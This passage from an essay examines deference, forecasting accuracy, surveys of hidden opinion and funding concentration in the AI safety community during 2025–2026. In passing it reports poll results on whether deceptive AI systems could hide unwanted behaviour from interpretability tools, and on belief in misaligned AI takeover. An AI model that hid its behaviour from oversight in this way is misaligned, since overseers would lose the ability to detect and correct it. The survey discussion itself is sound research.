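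In the discussion that followed, the philosopher Stefan Schubert defended deference more strongly, arguing that people naturally trust their own beliefs too much and that many effective altruists still defer too little. Kokotajlo disagreed and said excessive deference had frustrated him most on subjects he knew well, such as AI timelines. He also suspected that effective altruists only seem unusually deferential because they admit it, while people elsewhere say "I think X" without mentioning where they got the idea.

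Schubert advised giving other people's beliefs the same weight as one's own. As another participant in Joey's discussion pointed out, averaging can go wrong even when both people are sensible. Suppose two researchers both start with a 10% estimate of some risk. One finds evidence that takes her to 30%, and the other finds different evidence that takes him to 20%. Both pieces of evidence support a higher estimate, so she should combine them, which gives about 49%, whereas averaging would give 25%. If he has instead read the same evidence and judged it less convincing, she can reasonably move some way towards 20%. If he reached 20% by copying someone she has already taken into account, she should ignore his estimate.

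Members of a group often know more than outsiders about how its views developed. An economist writing on the EA Forum proposed using that knowledge to decide when to trust one's own group. Suppose half of a population initially thinks a claim is 33% likely to be true and the other half thinks it is 50% likely. Ruth then studies the claim. Her research has a 10% chance of justifying a rise of 17 percentage points, a 10% chance of justifying an equal fall, and an 80% chance of showing nothing useful. Afterwards she thinks the claim is 50% likely. Most people can't tell whether she started at 33% and found supporting evidence or started at 50% and found nothing useful. The second is eight times as likely, so they should raise their own estimates by only about 2 points. A friend who knows that Ruth started at 33% should raise her own estimate by 17 points.

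By this reasoning, AI safety researchers who began unworried and changed their minds after studying the subject deserve more weight than those who joined because they were already afraid. But members may remember their group's history in a flattering way. The economist also rejected the common reply that critics haven't studied the arguments. Mark Zuckerberg has studied AI risk far less than Yudkowsky, but he has presumably heard that Yudkowsky is alarmed and remains unconvinced. That is some evidence against the alarm, just as the fact that most people who know about a religion never look into it is some evidence against that religion.

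### Almost everyone expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that they mostly underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. If members of the community had talked one another into early dates, their forecasts should have mostly overestimated progress.

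Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, included his own mistakes.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
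| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth so far, and Todd's estimate of the length of tasks AI could complete seemed on track.

These results count against the view that early timelines are just a product of an echo chamber, because superforecasters and the public, who had the least reason to copy AI safety researchers, missed by the most. One of the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison was *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others that many people considered extreme when it appeared in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that to about 75%. The scenario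 predicted progress that was too fast, but most other forecasts were off by more in the opposite direction.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at people with views common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research.

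Accurate forecasts don't show that forecasters reached them independently. Todd's results also contain fewer independent tests than questions. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That judgement made several of his forecasts too low. Other forecasters may have made the same compromise, which would explain why so many missed in the same direction without copying anyone.

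None of this scoring tests the community's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Someone can be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether people will be able to control it.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts every few months, leaving a dated record of its members' views. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that expected later dates, found that three of the scenario's authors drifted towards its position during 2025. In early 2026, two of them moved back towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Four months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter.

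On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026)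 brought the story to defence officials in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

For the AI Futures Project, at least, new evidence explains a large change in forecast. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as their biggest reason. They calculated that it implied a speed-up from AI of at least 1.7 times, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance by November. Forecasters should revise their forecasts substantially after something that unlikely happens. The August forecast also makes it hard to argue that they had privately expected 2027 all along and had been afraid to say so until now.

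But few people could examine that evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence its staff found most informative. Much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Readers outside the two organisations could check some of the reasoning, but they had to rely more on METR's word than on evidence they could all see.

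Forecasts that rely on the same sources can't be counted as fully independent opinions. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when AI would replace the best researchers, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. One method extended the recent faster pace in a straight line, another extended Anthropic's published figures on how much of its work AI does, a third kept only the runs of the group's existing model that matched METR's estimates, and a fourth used people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. If Anthropic is an unusual company, or if METR misjudged the company's progress, several of these methods will be wrong together.

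Forecasters had relied on METR before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) used its measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. He found that this length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, down from 185 in 2024. The AI Futures Project's original model used the same measurements, although the group considered them a weak guide. Lifland and colleagues had added two other methods by August. METR's work is popular because few organisations measure these things as carefully. Each forecaster therefore has good reason to use it, but it is risky for all of them to rely on the same source.

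The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought many people were reacting to who delivered the message. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he complained that they should have shortened their timelines months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described this pace of development. He also worried that some were now going too far, and put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

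If Mowshowitz is right that the evidence was already available, the November shift may have been the end of a cascade rather than the beginning. People may have kept their later dates partly because respected forecasters did, until a credible public result gave them a reason to reconsider at once. They may also have distrusted companies that profit from exciting claims and waited for an outside check, which would have been reasonable. His complaint is consistent with both explanations.

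Open disagreement followed quickly. Tadepalli had first written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but on 22 November, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argued that people were changing their forecasts too fast. He pointed out that METR had measured how much AI speeds up AI research, while many people with long timelines doubt that AI that excels at AI research would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts at everything. That step might still require data from outside AI research that takes years to collect. METR's report has no evidence on that step, so it gives those people no reason to change their minds about it. He also thought that computing power for experiments explained part of the acceleration.

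Tadepalli's article is what one would hope to see if people were judging for themselves. He separated the evidence from the conclusion others had drawn from it, and he publicly withdrew an endorsement less than three weeks after METR published. In a strong reputational cascade, doing this would have damaged his standing. But we can't tell from one dissenting blog post how many other people simply adopted the new dates.

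A record of people's reasons for changing their timelines could show who judged the evidence and who deferred to others. The most useful entries would come from 5 to 9 November, after METR's report but before the AI Futures Project published its new forecast, because anyone who moved their predicted date much earlier in those five days could not have copied it from that forecast. People who changed their dates afterwards but had judged the evidence themselves should be able to say which finding changed their minds and which of the steps from faster research to superintelligence they accept. Their new dates should also vary, because they started from different models. If people whose predictions had been far apart all settled on 2027 and could cite only METR, Kokotajlo and Christiano, they would probably be counting one source three times, since Mowshowitz presents both men's new predictions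 as reactions to METR's report.

The record would become more valuable if METR revised its estimate, for example by concluding that Anthropic's progress had been only 1.3 times the historical rate. Forecasters who had reasoned from the original figure could work out how much to adjust their forecasts, but those who had adopted someone else's date would have to wait for that person to publish a new one.

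## Surveys: what researchers believe and what they think their colleagues believe

A pollster can ask forum users whose AI timelines they adopted and get fairly candid answers. Hidden disagreement is harder to survey, because someone who keeps a doubt from her colleagues may keep it from a pollster too. If 70% of researchers say they trust a funder's judgement, the figure is the same whether they all mean it or a third of them are hiding doubts. An ordinary opinion survey collects only one answer from each person, but to detect preference falsification, a pollster needs to estimate both what people privately believe and what they say publicly.

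### Four designs

The simplest way to measure how many researchers hide their views is to split respondents at random. Half answer anonymously, and half know their names will appear beside their answers. Suppose each group has 100 researchers, and 45% of the anonymous group but only 25% of the named group say they doubt a funder's judgement. The 20-point difference is an estimate of the share of researchers who hide that doubt, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Without the random split, the two groups might differ for other reasons. The design fails if respondents don't believe the promise of anonymity, and in a field of about 1,100 staff, many may not.

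A list experiment, like the one in the Saudi study of attitudes to working women, depends less on that promise, because participants report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. Suppose 400 researchers take part. Half see four harmless statements, such as "I have worked at a university", and agree with 2.10 of them on average. The other half also see "My main funder has poor judgement", and agree with 2.45 statements on average. The extra 0.35 means about 35% agree with the fifth statement. If only 20% agree when asked openly, about 15% are hiding their view.

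A sample of 400 people is too small. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the 35% is about 20 points, so the hidden share could be anything from zero to 35%. Even if all 1,100 people in the field took part, which is fewer than took part in the Saudi list experiment, the margin would be about 12 points. Researchers can reduce the margin by choosing harmless statements that offset one another, such as a preference for theory and a preference for experiments, so that most people agree with about the same number. If that cut the standard deviation to 0.6, the margin with 1,100 people would be 7 points. A list experiment could therefore detect widespread hiding in AI safety but would probably miss a hidden minority of 5%.

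In a third design, which the Saudi economists also used, respondents give their own opinions and their second-order beliefs, meaning what they think others believe. This design can detect pluralistic ignorance, works with small samples and needs no deception or elaborate lists. But people can misjudge colleagues who have never hidden their views, so it can't establish falsification by itself.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to use second-order beliefs to reward honest answers. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. Her answer then earns

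ln(share of people who gave it / share that people predicted on average),

where the average is a geometric one, and she earns more if her predictions are accurate. An answer pays if it turns out to be more common than people expected, so popular answers have no built-in advantage.

Suppose everyone knows that either 20% or 40% of researchers doubt an agenda, and considers the two equally likely. Vera doubts it. Her own doubt is some evidence that doubt is common, so she now considers 40% twice as likely as 20% and predicts that 33% of researchers are doubters. Researchers without doubts predict 29%. Admitting doubt earns about 0.27 points if the true share is 40% and loses about 0.39 if it is 20%. If the others answer honestly, Vera expects to gain 0.05 points by admitting her doubt and to lose 0.06 by denying it. She therefore does better by telling the truth, even though she knows she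 is in the minority.

The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs, which is a strong assumption for people who disagree about AI. The reward also has to outweigh whatever the respondent fears. A bonus of a few dollars may persuade someone to think harder or to stop flattering the pollster, but it won't persuade someone to answer truthfully if she thinks the answer could lose her a grant.

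### What alignment researchers expected of one another

Nobody seems to have run a list experiment or a randomised comparison of named and anonymous answers in the AI safety community. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (AE Studio, 2024) provides the main direct evidence, from a survey that used the third design. AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists who worked on other causes.

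The company recruited almost all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to donate $40 for each eligible respondent to an organisation of their choice. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30. About 80% had funding for their work, 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and 18% led or helped to lead an organisation. They rated their agreement with statements in the form "I think X" on a five-point scale, and later rated the same statements in the form "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X".

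The table gives the main results for alignment researchers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. "Capabilities" means what AI systems can do, whether safely or not.

| Subject | Respondents' own views | What they expected of the community |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most people expect it |
| Superintelligent AI within five years | Similar to AGI | Similar to AGI |
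| Alignment research that might also advance capabilities | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Whether alignment and capabilities research are mutually exclusive goals | No | Yes |
| What makes a person most effective | Less emphasis on intelligence, more on work ethic, collaboration and people skills | More emphasis on intelligence |
| Whether alignment should be more multidisciplinary | More than 55% agreed | Lukewarm |
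| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Fairly hopeful | Less hopeful |
| Most promising research directions | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | The same |

For most of these subjects, AE Studio described the direction of the gap in words but showed its size only in charts. The only multiple in the text is for effective altruists, who overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their community values intelligence. AE Studio described the effect as less dramatic among alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), a shorter version for alignment researchers alone, repeats the 2.5 figure without that qualification, probably by mistake. AE Studio has published the anonymised data, so readers can calculate the exact gaps.

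On timelines and capabilities research, AE Studio found pluralistic ignorance, in which people underestimate how many others agree with them. It had been looking for the reverse, a false-consensus effect.

The Saudi study suggested that people know one another's opinions on subjects they often discuss. Research directions fit that pattern, since respondents ranked them much as they expected the community to. But alignment researchers misjudged one another's timelines, even though they discuss them constantly. This may be because a researcher's papers and job show which topic she chose, whereas her colleagues learn her timeline only if she talks about it.

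### Misjudging colleagues when nobody is hiding

Respondents could have misjudged their colleagues' timelines even if everyone was open about their own. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers expect AGI within five years. Because they feel some urgency, they each write three forum posts a year on the subject, while the other 70 write one each. The forum then has 90 posts from people who expect AGI soon and 70 from people who don't. A reader who judges by the posts would think 56% of her colleagues expect AGI soon, when only 30% do.

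Capabilities research is a better candidate for real falsification. A researcher who thinks her work may slightly speed up AI, and considers that acceptable, has a reason to keep quiet if she expects colleagues to condemn her. But the gap could also exist because a few people argue loudly against such work while everyone else continues it. Two respondents complained that the questions on this subject were unclear, which may also explain some of the gap.

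One extra question would have helped separate these explanations: "Have you told your colleagues what you think about this?" If people with the apparently rare view had voiced their opinion less often than others had, and gave fear of disapproval as the reason, that would be evidence that they were hiding it. AE Studio compared people's private opinions with their guesses about the community, neither of which shows what they say in public.

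Some mistakes are also hard to explain by fear, since it is difficult to imagine a penalty for saying that alignment needs more psychologists or that good colleagues work hard. The company suggested that effective altruists had formed their picture of the movement from its main funders, because the best-funded causes were closer to what respondents expected others to favour than to what they favoured themselves. If so, people were inferring the group's opinion from its spending. That could happen in AI safety too, even if no funder had discouraged anyone from speaking.

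### Who answered the AE Studio survey

One commenter, who had started the survey and abandoned it, doubted the results because the form was long, many of its questions were compulsory and uninteresting, and AE Studio was new to the field. The commenter expected the people who finished it to be junior, less involved and less protective of their time. AE Studio replied with the funding and experience figures and a list of respondents' employers that included OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research. The list is weaker evidence than the figures because a single respondent was enough to add an employer.

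A respondent raised a more specific problem in the EA Forum discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. They had heard about the survey on the Slack workspace of AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose funding was then in doubt, and took part largely to earn it the $40 donation. They also weren't sure they deserved the label "alignment researcher". AI Safety Camp received 37 of the 93 donations from the alignment survey. The company answered that only 7 of 124 participants said they were involved with the programme, and that outsiders may have wanted to help because it had publicly asked for money.

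Answers to at least one question differed by experience. About 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with 75% of those who hadn't. The company said its main results held under this sort of filtering.

An unrepresentative sample is a bigger problem for this design than for an ordinary poll, because respondents predict the views of the whole community but the pollster checks their predictions against the sample. Suppose 60% of alignment researchers expect AGI within five years, but the busiest of that group skip the survey, so only 40% of respondents expect it. Respondents who correctly guess 60% will appear to be wrong by 20 points. The Saudi study avoided this problem by asking each man about the other men in his session, all of whom had answered.

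Something like this may have happened with the effective altruists. On average they rated AI risk at 3.84 out of 5 as a promising cause, but predicted that the community would rate it at 4.43. About 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but respondents predicted that more than 40% would. The team that ran a much larger survey of effective altruists objected that its own data looked like the predictions. AI risk and biosecurity ranked highest among more than 500 people working at effective altruist organisations, and among more than 800 doing direct work on some cause.

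AE Studio pointed out that it had asked how "promising" each cause was, while the other team had asked how much of the movement's resources it should get. The questions do differ, since a person might call a small cause promising and still want to spend more on a large one. The project's most precisely reported gap may therefore be mostly due to sampling and wording. The alignment half's findings on timelines and capabilities are plausible, but there is no larger survey to check them against, so they need repeating, preferably with a list of invitees so that the pollster knows who declined.

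### Dissent under researchers' own names

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the non-profit FAR.AI, describes 17 interviews with AI safety experts. McLean conducted them between March 2023 and February 2024 and quoted many of the experts by name. The experts knew they were speaking to someone in their own field, so their answers are closer to public statements than to private beliefs.

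McLean found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, and thought outsiders would underestimate how divided the field was. Seven people accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Nine thought the community relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, and eight thought it was too insular. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, although concern about safety had helped motivate the founding of all three. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

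These criticisms count against any claim that the community silences doubts about its basic strategy. They are less informative about people with more to lose. McLean sought senior people with varied opinions, and the head of an organisation is in little danger when its own website publishes his criticism. None of the interviewees came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, although several criticised it. McLean approached some of its staff, but no one was available. His counts also cover only people who raised a point unprompted or discussed it, so nine complaints about theory don't mean that the other eight interviewees were happy with it.

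Four interviewees thought that people in the field don't think enough for themselves. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected there were "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". According to AE Studio's summary of the written comments in its survey, which it produced with a language model, respondents similarly described a small, insular community in which a few thought leaders had too much influence. These are complaints about deference, and people can defer without hiding their views. McLean asked his interviewees for their independent impressions, but it's uncertain how independent their answers were.

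### Leaders and panels in 2026

In February 2026, organisers polled attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the estimates fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The median year by which respondents gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033, with individual answers from 2027 to 2045.

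This is a wide spread for a group chosen partly because its members worry about such risks. If attendees felt pressure to agree on a number, it was weak or they ignored it. The choice of whom to invite probably explains the low end better than pressure does, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

The survey's answers about priorities were more uniform. About 73% wanted the community to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to take power permanently. The group leaned very slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. A reader objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, given them widely read memos that emphasised the risk of a human takeover, and then reported their agreement as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser replied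 that the attendees had voted those memos up the reading list, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them.

The objection describes self-selection followed by deference, and the answers could still be sincere. The organisers could test for deference by comparing answers given before and after the memos went up. Next time, they could also ask attendees how they expect the others to answer. Without that question, the survey provides no evidence of whether the leaders misjudge one another. The people who declined to share their answers are also the ones a study of hidden views would need to include.

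In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, ran polls that superficially resemble a comparison of private and public opinion. A panel of 14 researchers answered privately, and visitors to the EA Forum then cast 1,444 votes in 15 public polls. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel leaned towards agreeing (+1.2) that further work on s-risks (risks of enormous suffering) mattered more than further work on existential risks, while the public voters leaned towards disagreeing (−1.2). In another poll, 84% of the public voters agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, whereas the panel was almost evenly divided (+0.4).

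The gaps can't show that anyone was hiding a view, because the two groups were different people. CaML warned that its panel was probably more interested in s-risks and animal welfare than alignment researchers in general, and the panel included people from Animal Ethics and other groups that work on those subjects. With only 14 people and a standard deviation of 3.2, the +1.2 has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so even the direction of the panel's lean is uncertain. CaML could have learned more by asking the same 14 people to vote again in public.

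### How the question and the sample change the answer

Differences of this size are common in surveys about AI risk, even when nobody has a reason to hide anything. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take a survey in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

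In a series of surveys, the research group AI Impacts has instead asked AI researchers for probabilities. Roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of human extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud because it is happening now. The groups also sort answers differently. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control, another 4%, separately from existential risk.

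O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. This is a fair criticism of the headlines such surveys produce, but an open question about the single greatest worry measures what comes to mind first, not how many people regard extinction as a serious possibility. A reader shown only the 3% could think the AI safety community is a fringe, while one shown only the 40% could think it speaks for the profession.

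Survey results depend at least as much on who responds. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. The table gives the average agreement with four of his statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
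|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

A pollster could change the overall average a lot by inviting more safety researchers. But the safety averages probably come from only seven people, since each is a multiple of one-seventh, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. They could agree because of the arguments they had studied, because of the kind of person who applies to such a fellowship, or because they influenced one another.

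Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. He concluded that better explanations might change minds. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

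Even within the safety community, small choices in how a survey is done can change the results. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI polled people who worked on long-term AI questions (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). The 44 respondents gave a median chance of 30% that AI systems failing to do what people wanted would drastically reduce the value of the future. A separate survey of 75 people at about the same time had a median of 10%, even though it also counted catastrophes from deliberate misuse, which should have raised the figure.

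Some of the difference comes from MIRI's staff, who made up 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey and averaged 80%, compared with 28% for people from other named organisations. In the larger survey, only 1 of 43 people came from MIRI. Bensinger also let people type any number, while the larger survey offered a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

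### Uneasy answers

Bensinger ran his survey partly because he suspected that worried researchers kept their estimates to themselves. He argued that people who call a disaster unlikely but worth preparing for sound like sober scientists, while those who call it likely sound like cranks. If he was right, anonymous estimates should be higher than signed ones. The results of his own survey were indeed higher than most of the estimates that individuals had published. But a commenter pointed out that three other anonymous surveys had produced notably lower figures, so the comparison gives his theory little support overall.

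Another commenter had felt this pressure when he took part in an August 2020 survey of researchers in alignment and long-term strategy. He worried that giving his real probabilities might make him or the community look weird, because he was putting 65% on things to which he expected reputable effective altruists to give 10%. He gave his true figures anyway, and recalled only that he *thought* the survey was anonymous. But after two conversations with people he expected to find high numbers off-putting, he noticed that his estimates of how soon transformative AI would arrive had been unusually low for him, although he hadn't meant to lower them.

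This is one person's memory. He was tempted to sound less alarmed than he was, the opposite of what critics of the community usually suspect. He also softened his views more in conversation than in the survey, so for him the anonymous form drew a more candid answer. By 2026 the temptation may have reversed in some workplaces, where a low estimate of the risk could seem stranger than a high one, so a pollster would need to allow for bias in both directions.

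Junior staff have more reason to be careful about what they say than the people who make up most of these samples. In *“Prestige Tax”* (April 2026), James-Hartree asked people with less than five years' experience at AI safety organisations to complete a four-minute anonymous survey about what they withhold from senior colleagues and why. He planned to distinguish technical disagreements from basic questions and complaints about the organisation, and to distinguish fear for one's reputation from reluctance to waste a senior person's time. He did not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

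His categories are well chosen, because a junior researcher who skips a basic question to save her manager's time isn't falsifying anything. The recruitment is a bigger problem, because the invitation told readers that silence is common, harmful and probably present in their own organisations. People with a grievance were therefore more likely to respond, and the other respondents had been told what to expect. If the results do appear, a high rate of silence would be hard to interpret unless the same questions were also put to junior staff in another field, such as machine-learning researchers who don't work on safety.

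## Funding: silence among grantees or selection by funders

AI safety research outside AI companies depends heavily on donations, and one organisation directs more than half of them. A researcher who doubts that organisation's strategy therefore has a reason to keep quiet. But a funder that backs only people who share its views would also hear only agreement, without any grantee hiding doubts.

### Who pays for the research

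Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient's share of the total for itself and twelve other grant-makers was about 72% in 2025 and 54% in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
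| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |

The fall to 54% depends on other funders carrying out their plans. By November 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants, and without its $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62%. The estimates also count some money twice, because Coefficient gives to organisations that make grants themselves.

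*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives Coefficient's own figures: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion on track for 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The 2024 and 2025 figures total $519 million, about two and a half times the $205 million that Transformer had reported for the period since January 2024.

Some of the other funders also spend Moskovitz's money. He is providing $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round, and the investor Jaan Tallinn is providing the rest. But other people choose those grants, so a grantee who has fallen out with Coefficient may still get funding there.

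Government funding is growing from a low base. The UK government's AI Security Institute says its Alignment Project has £27 million for alignment research. That is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August, and some of it comes from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies. In the United States, two government science agencies are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each.

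Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 could matter more. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. If they gave 1% of that to AI safety each year, they would match Coefficient. But much of it may go to other causes, and the pledges aren't legally binding. Many employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

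These new donors share an employer, a social circle and an interest in Anthropic's success, so a thousand of them may add only a few independent judgements. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, called Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new money. If so, the number of donors could rise a great deal without much change in who chooses the grants. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

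### Two funders with the same public record

Suppose 100 researchers apply for 20 grants. Sixty believe that interpretability will help make powerful AI safe, and forty doubt it. The funder also believes it will help.

One kind of funder chooses grantees on skill alone. If skill is unrelated to opinions about interpretability, the funder supports twelve researchers who believe in it and eight who doubt it. The eight expect to lose their grants if they criticise interpretability, so they leave their doubts out of everything they publish.

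Another kind of funder awards all 20 grants to researchers who believe in interpretability because it finds their proposals more convincing. These grantees write what they think. Under either funder, all 20 grantees publicly support interpretability.

| What an investigator could check | Grantees hide doubts | Funder selects believers |
|---|---|---|
| Doubters in a poll that grantees trust to be anonymous | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
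| Success rate of believers and doubters who applied | 20% and 20% | 33% and 0% |
| Effect of guaranteeing every grantee ten years of money | Up to 8 speak out | No change |
| Effect of a new funder with different views | Some existing grantees speak out | Existing grantees say the same, and new people with doubts get grants |

The success rates are the easiest of these to obtain, because a funder could calculate them from its own files. But it would also need to know what applicants thought before they applied. Their earlier forum posts and papers would be better evidence of this than their proposals, where doubters may hide their doubts.

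Real selection is probably milder, but its effects add up. Suppose 60 believers and 40 doubters have grants, and each year the funder renews 90% of believers' grants and 70% of doubters'. After five years, about 35 believers and 7 doubters still have grants, so the believers' share has risen from 60% to 84%. Yet each year the funder renewed most doubters' grants, and no one had much reason to complain.

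The funder may also have acted in good faith, since someone who expects interpretability to work will honestly rate a project built on the opposite assumption as less promising. Forum users disagreed about when this becomes a problem. One said that an animal rights foundation can surely prefer applicants who care about animals. Another worried that a funder can start by selecting people who share its basic assumption and gradually come to select people who share its conclusions. That worry seems right. A funder concerned about AI catastrophe can reasonably reject applicants who don't care about it, but if it also rejects those who care and disagree about the remedy, it will learn less from the research it pays for.

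The way funders find people leaves plenty of room for selection. Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grants through their own research, and Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests. FAR.AI has used a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to fund other researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacks the staff to evaluate applications. This is a sensible way to save time, but it excludes anyone whom no such expert nominates, and a study of grantees would miss those people.

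Coefficient has sped up its decisions by involving fewer people, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. This could help unusual projects, which have fewer people to convince, but it also makes grantees more dependent on one person's opinion. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a forum post from July 2026, describes strategy meetings its writer attended where organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" The question is evidence of influence, but it doesn't establish that anyone hid a view, since any organisation with one large customer would ask it.

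### *Democratising Risk*

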